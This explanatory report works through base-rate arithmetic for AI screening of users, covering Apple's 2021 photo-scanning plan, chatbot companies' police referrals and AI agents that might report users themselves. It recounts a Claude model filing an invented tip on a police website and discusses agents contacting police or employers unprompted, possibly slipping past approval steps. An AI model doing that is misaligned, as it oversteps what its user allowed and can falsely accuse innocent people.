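# Error rates and base rates when AI agents screen their own users

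## What is being estimated, and the arithmetic of rare events

Screening means applying one test to everyone in a population to find the few who have some condition or have done some act. Doctors screen for diseases, security agencies screen employees for spies, and internet companies screen uploaded images for known pictures of child abuse. An AI system that reads its user's messages, files and photographs could screen for crimes in the same way and report what it found to the police. The consequences would depend on how often the system errs and on what share of the screened people have done what it looks for. That share is called the base rate, and for serious crimes it is very small.

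An on-device agent is an AI system that runs on the user's own phone or computer, can read its contents and can act, for instance by sending a message. Many people already let AI agents organize their emails and texts, according to Scripps News' *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026). Suppose an on-device agent reads a woman's messages and photographs, classifies one of them as evidence of a crime, and sends a report to the police. How likely is it that she committed the crime? If the same agent ran on every phone in a country, how many innocent people would it accuse, and how many offenders would it miss?

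Two events in 2026 came close to this. *You are never truly anonymous* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Florida deputies arrested a woman at home after Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, reported a chat in which she had allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. According to the arrest report, as covered in Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), Claude's safety systems flagged the threats, and a human review followed before law enforcement became involved. Anthropic had not confirmed the case. The second event was a false tip, submitted on July 18 by a Claude model that Anthropic had set to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and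 nobody forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Neither event quite matches the case in question, because the Florida report came from a company that monitors its chatbot and the Philadelphia tip had nothing to do with the agent's own user. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published case of on-device agents reporting their own users across a whole population, so any estimate has to use error rates from similar systems.

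The Florida case shows two steps that are easy to confuse. The arithmetic starts with the first, the flag, which is an automatic signal that an item or account may be reportable. At that point nobody outside the company knows about it. The second is the report, which is a flag that has gone on to the police or to a clearing house such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

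### Four counts and three rates

Everyone a screen examines falls into one of four groups, shown in a two-by-two table. The letters labelling the groups come from *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review of lie-detector tests by a committee of the US National Research Council.

| | Real case | Innocent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | a | b | a + b |
| Not flagged | c | d | c + d |
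| Total | a + c | b + d | n |

Three rates come out of these counts:

- The **base rate**, p = (a + c) / n, is the share of screened people (or items) that really are what the screen looks for, over a stated period.
- The **sensitivity**, s = a / (a + c), is the share of real cases that the screen flags.
- The **false positive rate**, f = b / (b + d), is the share of innocent people (or items) that the screen flags.

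Sensitivity uses only the column of real cases, and the false positive rate uses only the column of innocent people, so neither has to change if real cases become ten times rarer. A person who has just learned of a flag needs to know the share of flags that are right, a / (a + b), which is calculated from the top row. Statisticians call this share positive predictive value or precision. It uses both columns, so it falls a great deal when real cases become rarer. The same information can be expressed as the ratio b / a, the number of innocent people flagged for each real case flagged, which the Council calls the false positive index. An index of 1 means that half the flags are right, and an index of 199 means that one in 200 is.

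All of these rates need a unit. A false positive rate of one in a million photographs is much worse than one in a million people, because a phone may hold thousands of photographs.

Error rates also require an agreed definition of a real case, which is hard to settle. Of the first 2,000 people whom the US Department of Energy tested in a polygraph program meant to find spies and saboteurs, 85 gave suspicious results, then admitted a minor security lapse, and were cleared. Some representatives of the program took this as proof of high accuracy, since all 85 had admitted to something. The National Research Council pointed out that all 85 were false positives if the target was serious breaches. If the target was any lapse, the test had probably missed a great many people, because almost everyone with a security clearance has committed at least one.

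An agent that looks for "drug dealing" or "threats" would have the same problem. In 2021, Europol, the EU's police agency, was using a list of some 5,000 words for drugs and guns. *Bugs in our Pockets*, a paper published that year on client-side scanning (checking content on the user's device, usually before it is encrypted and sent), predicted that running such a list on everyone's phone would produce many false positives among law-abiding hunters, gun collectors and writers. If a developer declared that the list detects talk about guns, those matches would no longer count as errors.

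### From error rates to the share of flags that are right

Take n people. Of these, p·n are real cases, and the screen flags s of them, which gives p·s·n correct flags. The other (1 − p)·n are innocent, and the screen flags f of them, which gives (1 − p)·f·n false ones. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives

**share of flags that are right = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)**

This is Bayes' theorem applied to a yes-or-no test. The population size n cancels out, so if the three rates stay the same, the share is the same whether a company screens ten thousand people or a billion, although the number of people it represents grows with n.

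Half of the flags are wrong when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which happens when f = p·s / (1 − p). For rare conduct, 1 − p is almost exactly 1, so f is about p·s at this point. Since sensitivity cannot exceed 1, a screen for something found in one person in 100,000 needs a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 or lower for at least half its flags to be right. If the screen finds only half of the real cases, the limit drops to one in 200,000. For nine flags in ten to be right, f must be 1/9 of the value at which half are right, and for 99 in 100 it must be 1/99 of that value.

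Dividing a screen's actual false positive rate by its break-even value gives exactly the false positive index. A screen whose false positive rate is 50 times the break-even value therefore flags 50 innocent people for each real case it catches.

When the behavior being screened for is rare, sensitivity affects the share of flags that are correct much less than the false positive rate does. Going from 50% sensitivity to perfect detection only doubles the number of correct flags, while the false positive rate can differ between two screens by a factor of thousands. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) gives the example of software that watches for break-ins on a hypothetical site with 100,000 events a day, two of them real attacks. If the software caught both attacks and raised a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, it would produce two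 real alarms and one false one a day, so about 66% of its alarms would be right. Cutting its sensitivity to 70% would lower that figure only to 58%. Raising the false alarm rate to one in 1,000 would lower it to about 2%, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems, and he doubted that anyone would still react to the alarms if only 2% were right.

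### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The best-known worked example comes from the polygraph review. The committee imagined 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, so p is one in 1,000. It assumed a lie detector better than any it had evidence for, with an accuracy index of 0.90. The index summarizes how well a test separates liars from truthful people across all possible cutoffs, and runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1.0 for a perfect test. The median in the 52 sets of laboratory data the National Research Council analysed was 0.86, and the committee thought the research figures most likely overstated accuracy in the field.

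If the examiners set the cutoff so that the test detects 80% of spies, the counts come out as follows.

| | Spy | Loyal employee | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fails the test | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 |
| Passes the test | 2 | 8,392 | 8,394 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The false positive rate is 1,598 out of 9,990, or 16%. By the formula, the chance that an employee who fails is a spy is 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.1598), or about 0.5%, the same as 8 out of 1,606. The false positive rate is 200 times the break-even rate of 0.08%, so about 200 loyal employees fail for each spy who does. Passing also provides little information, since it raises an employee's chance of being loyal only from 99.9% to 99.98%.

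A stricter cutoff reduces false accusations but lets more spies through. The next table compares the committee's three cutoffs, with the same test applied to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty.

| Cutoff set to detect | Spies flagged (of 10) | Loyal employees flagged | Share of flags that are right | All employees classified correctly | Share of flags that are right among suspects |
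| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% of the guilty | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% | 84.0% | 83% |
| 50% of the guilty | 5 | 340 | 1.4% | 96.6% | 94% |
| 20% of the guilty | 2 | 39 | 4.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

(The figures hold up when recalculated, with one small slip. A sentence in the Council's text gives 9,959 correct classifications at the strictest cutoff, but that is the number of people who passed, eight spies included. The right count is 9,953.)

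Even at the strictest cutoff, where eight of the ten spies pass, about 95% of the people who fail are loyal. Among the suspects, with the same test and cutoffs, a large majority of those who fail are guilty. The difference comes entirely from the base rate. When half the population is guilty, there is one innocent person for each guilty one. When one person in 1,000 is a spy, there are 999, so the false positive index is 999 times higher. The National Research Council compared the effects of the test's accuracy, the cutoff and the base rate, and found that the base rate mattered by far the most.

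The committee based its invented example on a simple model of how test scores are distributed and warned against taking the numbers literally, though it expected any credible model to give the same orders of magnitude. The base rate is also invented, and it may be too high. The committee mentions one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the history of the FBI. At a base rate of one in 100,000, the most lenient cutoff would flag about 20,000 loyal people for each spy.

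The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening employees. It said that if agencies used it anyway, a failed test should only trigger a detailed investigation and never be the basis for a personnel decision. In a reporting system, a result like this can justify a flag but not a report.

### Why "99% accurate" says so little

Axelsson also gives a medical example. A test is positive for 99% of sick people and negative for 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 100 are sick, of whom 99 test positive, and 999,900 are healthy, of whom 9,999 test positive. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 1% chance of being ill.

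If half the population had the disease, a positive result from the same test would be right 99% of the time. If one person in 100 had it, the figure would be 50%, and at one in 100,000 it would be about 0.1%. The test is 99% accurate in all three cases. Ignoring how common the disease is when interpreting a result is called the base-rate fallacy, and Axelsson admits that the result surprised him too.

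The phrase can have an even weaker meaning, the share of all classifications that are correct. By that measure, the lie detector looks best at the cutoff where it misses most of the spies. A rule that declares every employee loyal without testing anybody scores 99.9%, higher than any of the three cutoffs. *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (Meehl and Rosen, 1955) raised this problem for psychological tests. For a rare condition, a test has a higher percentage correct than a rule that flags nobody exactly when most of its flags are right, which requires a false positive rate below the break-even value.

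Published accuracy figures need care because testing a detector often requires many real cases. In polygraph studies of specific incidents, often about half the examinees were guilty, and almost always more than a fifth were. If a detector makes one error in 100 on both real cases and innocent material, 99% of its flags will be correct on a test set split evenly between the two. If the same detector, with the same error rates, runs on the phones of a population where one person in 100,000 is a real case, only about one flag in 1,000 will be correct, assuming one decision per person.

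Estimating what on-device reporting would do starts with specifying what the system scans and who files the report. The next steps are to estimate the base rate of the conduct and to measure the detector's error rates on known images and on new content, including content from people who try to fool it. The estimate then requires converting errors per item into errors per person, accounting for human review, and scaling the result up to a billion users. Statistics from programmes that already report people provide a check. The last step is to ask how probable a real case should be before anyone calls the police.

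## Describe the system: what is scanned, where, and who files the report

A report to the police is the last of several steps. Software scans content and flags some of it, and a person may review the flagged material before a company or an agent sends anything outside. Some designs add an account threshold, the number of flagged items an account must reach before anyone looks at it. Each step removes some false flags but also loses some real cases, so an estimate has to start from the steps in a particular design.

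The rates of the links multiply. Let s₁ be the share of real cases that pass the first link, s₂ the share of those that also pass the next one, and so on, and let f₁, f₂ and so on be the same shares for innocent people. For the whole chain,

**S = s₁ · s₂ · s₃ · …** and **F = f₁ · f₂ · f₃ · …**

Replacing s and f with S and F in the formula for the share of flags that are right gives the share of reports that are right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software flags 90% of real cases and one innocent person in 1,000, and that reviewers report 80% of the real cases they see and 1% of the innocent people. S is then 72% and F is one in 100,000. If one person in 100,000 is a real case, about 42% of the reports are right. Without the reviewers, about 0.9% would be right.

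The rate for each link has to be measured on the people who reached that link. The only innocent material reviewers see is what the software has wrongly flagged, which is harder to judge than ordinary photographs or chats, so an error rate measured on ordinary material would understate their errors. Coverage also limits S. If a third of the people who hold illegal images keep them somewhere the system does not scan, S cannot exceed two thirds, however good the detector is.

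What is scanned, where it is scanned, and who files the report differ among the plan Apple announced in 2021, the monitoring chatbot companies run in 2026, and an agent that contacts outsiders itself.

| Link | Apple's 2021 plan | Chatbot monitoring | Agent that reports by itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content | Photos on their way to iCloud Photos | Chats and uploaded files | Whatever the user lets the agent read |
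| Place of the check | The phone, then Apple's servers | The company's servers | The user's device or a hosted computer |
| Flag | Match with a list of known images | Matching and classifiers | The model's own judgement |
| Account threshold | 30 matching images | None published | None |
| Human review | Apple's reviewers | Trained reviewers | Possibly none |
| Sender and recipient | Apple, to NCMEC | The company, to the police or NCMEC | The agent, to anyone it can reach |

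### Apple's plan for iCloud Photos

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would look for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) among the pictures people store in iCloud Photos, its online photo library. The phone would do the matching before uploading each photo. A function called NeuralHash would compute a perceptual hash, a short code that is the same or nearly the same for similar-looking images. Apple would include an encrypted list of codes from known abuse images in the operating system, and the phone would compare the photo's code with that list. It would then upload the photo with a "voucher" containing what Apple called a visual derivative, such as a low-resolution copy.

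Apple's servers could have decrypted the vouchers for matching photos only after an account passed a threshold of 30 matching images. Apple chose that number to keep the chance of wrongly exposing an account at one in a trillion.

*More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, an Educated Guesswork blog post reviewing Apple's technical documents, describes the next step, in which a second perceptual hash, independent of NeuralHash, would check the low-resolution copies against the known images. Apple added this step because someone might alter innocent pictures so that NeuralHash matched them to the list. The second hash would have to stay secret, since an attacker who knew both functions could try to make an image that matched under both. Running it only on servers makes it easier to protect, and Apple could replace it without changing the software on phones.

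The last step was review by people at Apple. Apple received only a list of codes that child safety organizations had computed from abuse images, never the images themselves, so its reviewers could not have compared a user's photo with the original. They would presumably have judged whether the small copy showed abuse. If they confirmed the finding, Apple would have closed the account and reported it to NCMEC, which passes reports on to the police.

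The list determines what counts as a real case in this design, and critics objected to it more than to any error rate. The Center for Democracy and Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, two US digital rights groups, feared that governments would force Apple to add other kinds of content. Apple answered that it would include a code only if at least two child safety organizations, under different governments, had supplied it. It also promised to publish a fingerprint of the list so that users could check that everyone had the same list. Educated Guesswork argued that these protections were weaker than they looked. Two governments could agree to put each other's images on their lists. Apple could also ship one worldwide list containing every country's entries and sort the matches by country on its servers. Users would also have to trust their phones to display the fingerprint correctly.

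Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the matching was part of storing photos in iCloud and did not touch pictures in messages or on the web. Educated Guesswork replied that Apple had chosen to build the system this way and that no technical limit kept it from scanning more. Apple's reviewers would work from the small copies, so they did not need the photo to be in iCloud. Apple also supplies the software that many apps use to display images, and at the time it required every iPhone browser to use its own engine, so in principle it could have made a voucher for any picture shown on the screen.

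The choice of which images to scan makes a large difference to the estimate. Scanning only iCloud Photos leaves out people who do not use it, which lowers S. Scanning every displayed image would greatly increase the number of comparisons per person, and with it the number of chance matches. Apple's threshold of 30, which was worked out for photo libraries, would then no longer give the same protection.

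Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 after the criticism and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023 it explained, much as its critics had, that scanning for one kind of content would open the door to bulk surveillance. The plan never produced a report, so nobody measured how its reviewers would have performed. NeuralHash was already on people's iPhones, and in August 2021 researchers extracted a copy from a released version of iOS.

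### What chatbot companies do

A chatbot company receives the whole conversation on its own servers, so it can scan there without software on the user's device or Apple's cryptography. Neither OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, nor Anthropic has published a minimum number of flagged uploads for reporting an account, and one upload can be enough.

OpenAI's clearest rules concern child abuse. *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes hash matching against known images, which come from OpenAI's own child safety team and a library from Thorn, a nonprofit that builds tools against child abuse. The company also uses a Thorn classifier to detect new images that are not on any list, and other classifiers to examine the context of the conversation. Human experts review a case only when a classifier has flagged it. OpenAI reports all instances of child sexual abuse material (CSAM),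 including requests for it, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) and immediately bans the account. If abuse seems to be continuing, staff investigate further and send a supplementary report to help NCMEC prioritize the case.

Reviewers see only what the classifiers flag. They can raise the share of reports that are right by correcting false flags, but they cannot raise sensitivity because they never see the cases the classifiers missed.

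OpenAI's statements leave it unclear what counts as a case. In one place it says that it reports anyone who tries to generate or upload CSAM or the broader category of exploitation material. Elsewhere it says that it bans accounts for sexual role-play and stories about minors, and reports them when apparent CSAM is involved. If a user writes such a story without any image, banning them could be correct and reporting them could be wrong, depending on which statement applies. Anyone comparing reports with real cases would first have to settle which one does.

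In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new detection tool and "interventions that interrupt harmful behavior" and direct people to help. The company presents these measures as building on its existing work to detect, block and report abuse, so the reporting rule still seems to apply. The interventions may interrupt some users before they do anything reportable, which would lower the base rate among those the system goes on to screen.

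There is no list of known examples for threats of violence, and the decision to report depends much more on the reviewers. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* described the company's earlier rule. When a user seemed to be planning to harm others, software routed the conversation to a small team trained on the usage policies. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company "may" refer the case to the police. It did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

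OpenAI has since worded its policy more firmly and loosened the test for contacting the police. According to *Our commitment to community safety*, from April 2026, the company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. A conversation can now meet the test even if the user never mentions a target, a means or a time.

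In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company's software had detected the account of the future Tumbler Ridge attacker in June 2025, and that the company banned the account after human review without telling the police. Under its new criteria, OpenAI would refer the same account to the police. The software flagged the account under the old criteria too, so the difference lies entirely in the human review. Looser criteria must also lead to more reports about people who were venting, joking or writing fiction. OpenAI has not published how many more, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change made the average report more or less reliable.

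According to the letter, the attacker had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the police had made the attacker's name public, although it has a system for recognizing banned users who return. An estimate therefore can't treat the number of accounts as the number of people. O'Leary also promised in the letter that OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds at which its software detects potential violence, so an error rate measured in one quarter may not hold in the next.

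Besides the police, OpenAI may alert parents who have linked their account to a teenager's. These parents cannot read the conversations, and OpenAI alerts them only in rare cases, after trained reviewers have looked at signs of danger. Such an alert is a report in the everyday sense, with consequences for the teenager, but it would not appear in any count of police referrals.

OpenAI's reviewers may soon be unable to check most flags for some business customers. Under "zero data retention", the company does not keep a customer's content. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* previews a design called Private Safety Processing, in which automated review runs over the customer's data and OpenAI sees only the category and severity of an alert. The customer gets the full alert and chooses whether to share the content. The customer, who may be the employer of the person flagged, would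 then in practice decide whether to tell the police.

Anthropic has published less about its procedure, and much of what outsiders know comes from individual cases. In the Florida case, reviewers read the flagged messages because of their severity, according to press accounts of the arrest report. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) also describes an earlier referral in San Francisco. A user made a threat on a Friday afternoon in August, and Anthropic notified the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. It also banned the account. A spokesperson said this was the company's safeguards process working as intended.

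Brinsa, who runs a consulting firm, complains that Anthropic's policies describe what the company may do but omit who does it, how fast, and against what threshold. They also omit what happens to flagged conversations that fall short of the threshold. Erard (2026), in *Polémica con Claude por su nueva política de privacidad*, covered a dispute in June over whether Claude's new privacy terms allowed Anthropic to give users' personal data to third parties such as the police. Legal permission to share data would not show how often the company does so.

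Researchers have only begun to compare such policies. *AI Accomplices?*, a paper by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno, examines what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta say on their websites about violent content. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published it in November 2026. The paper does not cover OpenAI, so it cannot compare OpenAI's referral rules with Anthropic's.

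Neither company has published how many conversations its software flags, what share of those flags its reviewers uphold, or how many referrals turned out to be mistaken. OpenAI reported more than 200 police referrals for the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that it gave no baseline. The company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin (2026) in *ChatGPT teen safety*. The report would be most useful if it included the number of flags and their outcomes along with the number of referrals.

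### An agent that contacts someone itself

In an ordinary chat window, a model can only write to its user. Any report comes from the company's staff, which is the point of Brinsa's title. An agent with access to an email account or a web browser could write to the police directly. It would then flag the user, decide to report and send the report in one step, perhaps within seconds, and there might be no account threshold or human review in between.

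Such an agent works from its training and instructions rather than a fixed list, and it can treat anything it reads as evidence of any crime. Apple's design could match only images that child safety organizations had already identified, so an auditor could in principle have examined every entry. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, an agent might report a message one day and not report it the next. The false positive rate depends on the particular model and its instructions, so an update can change it. Developers have tested agents that found evidence of wrongdoing and could contact outsiders, but the scenarios were artificial, and the results do not translate directly into a rate per user.

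Without an account threshold, an agent might file a report after misreading a single line from a novel or a joke between friends, whereas Apple's system would have ignored the first 29 matches. Without a reviewer, the recipient is the first person to check the report. In the Philadelphia case, nothing stopped the Claude model's invented tip before it reached the police website. With the hypothetical rates given earlier, removing human review cut the share of correct reports from 42% to under 1%. To reach 42% without review, an agent would have to make far fewer false flags than the software in that example.

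An agent that sends its own reports could send them to anyone it can reach, including an employer, a relative or a journalist. A false accusation sent to an employer can get someone fired without the police ever hearing of it. A company that files reports can count them and follow up on what happened. If millions of agents each sent their own, nobody would know the total unless the agents also notified their developer.

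Some consumer agents already have many of the abilities this would require. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, always-on agents in ChatGPT that can work without being prompted each time. According to *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026), they run on their own cloud computers and work across the apps the user connects. A Dot is therefore not an on-device agent, though it may read much of the same material. Because it runs on hosted machines, the kind of company monitoring ChatGPT already has could cover it too. Within one product, both the company's reviewers and the agent itself could then report users to the police, and an estimate would have to add up the reports from both.

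OpenAI designed the controls on its Dots to keep users in charge. *Introducing dots* lists permissions and the review and approval of actions, and *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) adds rules that users can set themselves and a separate check before a Dot acts. If an agent must ask its user before it emails a stranger, however, the user reviews any report about himself. Guilty users would refuse to send it, and so would most innocent ones. Reports would get through only where the approval step did not apply or the agent got around it, and in those cases nobody would have checked the accusation.

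Detection can already run entirely on a personal computer. A speaker in a transcript on sayit.archive.tw describes using gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model from OpenAI that compares any text with a written policy and explains its verdict. It runs on the speaker's laptop in airplane mode and sends nothing to OpenAI. This covers the first two steps in the chain. The user chooses the policy, and nobody else learns the result. To make it a reporting system, a developer would need to add a network connection and an instruction to send reports over it.

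There seems to be no published example so far of an on-device feature that reads a user's messages or photos and reports suspected crimes to anyone other than the user or a parent. Apple's Communication Safety, which checks for nudity in pictures on children's devices, warns the child and does not tell Apple what it found. Phones do contact outsiders by themselves in one situation, a suspected car crash. Apple's Crash Detection alerts the owner, who can cancel, and calls the emergency services if the owner does not respond. An innocent person would want the same chance to cancel an accusation before it went out, but a guilty person would use it too.

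Decisions per person are also harder to count for an agent than for the other designs. Apple's software would have made one comparison for each uploaded photo, and a chatbot monitor makes one or more decisions for each conversation. An agent that works all day may reconsider the same messages many times, with a small chance of misreading them each time. An error rate per decision is therefore of little use for estimating the risk to its user unless the developer also states how often the agent checks.

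## Estimate how rare reportable conduct is

The base rate likewise depends on a unit, a period and a definition of what counts as a case.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people each keep 2,000 photos on their phones, and that 1,000 of them have 20 illegal images each. Then one person in 1,000 has illegal images, but only one photo in 100,000 is illegal. If 100 of those 1,000 people got their first illegal image in the past year, one person in 10,000 became a case that year. The largest of these rates is 100 times the smallest. A base rate per person can be used to calculate the share of flags that are correct only if the false positive rate is also per person and covers the same period.

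The first year of scanning is also unusual because the first scan covers everything people have stored, including the material of all 1,000 holders. If the company finds these holders and closes their accounts, the holders in later scans will mostly be new cases, perhaps 100 a year. Later scans will also check fewer photos, so false flags should fall too, though not necessarily by the same factor.

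The choice of target can matter even more than the unit. Illegal content is already on the device when software scans it. A stated intention is there too, but someone has to judge whether the writer meant it. A future act may never happen. Suicidal thoughts, for example, are far more common than suicides. Platformer, a technology newsletter, cites a National Alliance on Mental Illness figure that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. About 800,000 people die by suicide worldwide each year, according to Fanshawe and Fazel (2021), in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*. That is roughly one person in 10,000, or 0.01%. Young Americans differ from the world population, but hardly enough to explain a gap of more than a thousandfold.

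### Possession of child abuse images

Police records count only people who get caught, so the best evidence on how many people view child sexual abuse images comes from anonymous surveys. *Exploring Patterns of Men's Self-Reported Sexual Behaviours, Feelings, and Interests Towards Children* (Whitten, Salter and Woodlock, 2026) uses survey answers collected in late 2022 from 4,918 men in Australia, the UK and the US. Of these men, 3.5% said that since turning 18 they had knowingly and deliberately viewed pornographic material containing someone under 18. The share was 2.5% in Australia, 3.0% in the UK and 5.2% in the US.

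The 3.5% figure is not the share of phones that hold such images. The question covered any viewing in adult life, and viewing need not leave a file. A man who looked once, ten years ago, on a computer he has since thrown away counts in the survey, but a scan of his phone would find nothing. The survey also left out women. If half of adults are men and no women view such images, 3.5% of men is 1.75% of adults.

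The recruitment, which the same researchers describe in *The Prevalence and Correlates of Child Sexual Offending Behaviours and Attitudes* (2026), could have made the figure too high or too low. They used paid panels that people join voluntarily, and they could not calculate a response rate because they could not find out how many men had been invited. The invitation named online child abuse as the topic. Dynata, the panel company they first hired, refused to run the survey and called the subject "immoral". Some offenders surely lied despite the promise of anonymity.

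Careless answers can inflate estimates of rare behavior, just as false positives inflate the number of flags. Of the 6,577 people who completed the survey, the researchers removed 1,506 who failed an attention check and 115 who admitted answering dishonestly. If 2% of the remaining men had still ticked yes or no at random, their answers would account for about one percentage point of the 3.5%. However, the researchers counted "unsure" as no, which could make the estimate too low. In Australia, 2.5% of the men were unsure whether they had deliberately viewed such material, the same share as said they had.

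Other surveys give quite different numbers. *Adolescents in the Dunkelfeld*, a study of minors who seek help because they use abuse images, collects several of them.

| Who answered | What they reported | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,918 men in Australia, the UK and the US | Deliberate viewing since age 18 | 3.5% |
| 5,023 Czech men | Use in the past six months, children before puberty | 3.1% |
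| The same Czech men | Use in the past six months, children around puberty | 9.7% |
| 5,021 Czech women | Use in the past six months, children before puberty | 1.6% |
| 8,718 German men | Use of abuse images | 1.7% or 2.4% |
| 5,512 English-speaking adults of all genders | Having viewed abuse images | 13.5% |

The German row has two figures because *Adolescents in the Dunkelfeld* gives 1.7% for that survey and Whitten and colleagues give 2.4%. *Child sex tourism* reports that the German sample also overrepresented men aged 30 to 49 and men with higher education. In the Czech survey, changing the age of the children in the question tripled the share of men counted.

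Whitten and colleagues also pooled five earlier studies of online offending, a broader category than viewing images, and got 5.2%. Results varied so much across the studies that a new one could plausibly produce a figure anywhere from 2.2% to 12.0%.

None of these surveys measured how many people have illegal images on their phones now. The share is probably well below the share who have ever viewed them, so one adult in 100 seems a reasonable upper estimate, and the calculation is worth repeating with one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. The rate a company can see may be lower still, because most people who have such images presumably do not upload them to a chatbot. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the first half of 2026, about one for every 6,300 of the 800 million weekly users that ChatGPT had in late 2025.

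### Threats and acts of violence

There seem to be no published figures on how many people threaten violence in chats with an AI system. OpenAI announced its police referrals for the third quarter of 2026 without breaking them down by outcome or place, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out. OpenAI also did not define the "warning signs" its systems look for or say how many accounts it had banned or paused. It plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 covering the second half of 2026, with updates every six months.

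An invented example can show how the two targets differ. Suppose that in a population of a million people, 50 commit a serious attack in a year, which is close to the US homicide rate of the early 2020s, and 2,000 write something that a reasonable reader would take as a threat. Even if all 50 attackers are among those 2,000, only 2.5% of the people who make threats go on to attack anyone. If half of the attackers never write anything threatening, the share is 1.25%, and a screen of people's messages would miss those 25 attackers.

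Even a classifier that identified threats perfectly would therefore be wrong about the danger at least 97 times in 100. But threatening someone can itself be a crime, so a report about a threat may be correct even if the writer would never have hurt anyone.

### Suicidal crisis

OpenAI has published more about suicide than about violence. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users at the time, that is about 1.2 million people. The company also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

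The message rate is a third of the user rate, even though it also counts implicit signs and thoughts without a plan. It is lower because people in crisis write many ordinary messages too. The gap is wider for psychosis or mania, at 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. Some users show signs of more than one problem, so adding the categories would count them more than once.

The weekly figure can't be converted to a yearly one without knowing how many people show these signs repeatedly. If the same people showed them every week, the yearly rate would also be 0.15%. If different people showed them each week, the yearly rate would be 52 times as high, about 7.8%. Either could be the base rate for an agent that reports each person at most once a year.

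OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its definitions and methods developed. It has since changed what it looks for. In May 2026 it described short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next, because a request that looks harmless alone may look different after an earlier one. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports better responses in its tests but does not update the estimated share of users. A system that remembers earlier conversations could find more cases in the same population even if no one's behavior changed.

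### Correcting a rate measured with a faulty classifier

Companies often measure how common something is by running a classifier and counting its flags. That count includes false flags and leaves out missed cases. Converting it to a base rate requires the classifier's error rates, and estimating how many flags are right requires the base rate. Using the flagged rate as the base rate is circular because it assumes the classifier makes no errors.

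OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its October 2025 estimates that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations, as with tests for rare diseases. It did not publish its classifier's sensitivity or false positive rate, or say whether it had corrected its 0.15% estimate for errors.

The flagged rate is the denominator of the formula for the share of flags that are right, p·s + (1 − p)·f. Solving for p, the true rate, gives

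**true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)**

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI models that grade other models' output. If a classifier flags 0.15% of users, with a false positive rate f of 0.1% and a sensitivity s of 90%, the true rate is (0.15 − 0.1) / (90 − 0.1), or about 0.056%. Among 100,000 users, the classifier would flag about 150, 50 correctly and 100 wrongly, and miss about six of the 56 real cases.

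The answer depends heavily on f. With the flagged rate still at 0.15% and sensitivity at 90%, the results are as follows.

| Assumed false positive rate | True rate | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.167% | 100% |
| 0.05% | 0.111% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 0.056% | 33% |
| 0.14% | 0.011% | 7% |
| 0.2% | −0.056% | impossible |

Sensitivity has less effect. If s were 50% instead of 90%, with f at 0.1%, the true rate would be 0.1%, less than twice the estimate at 90%. A rate can't be negative, so the value in the last row means that at least one of the three numbers is wrong or the sample was too small. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that this impossible result occurs when the flagged rate is below the false positive rate.

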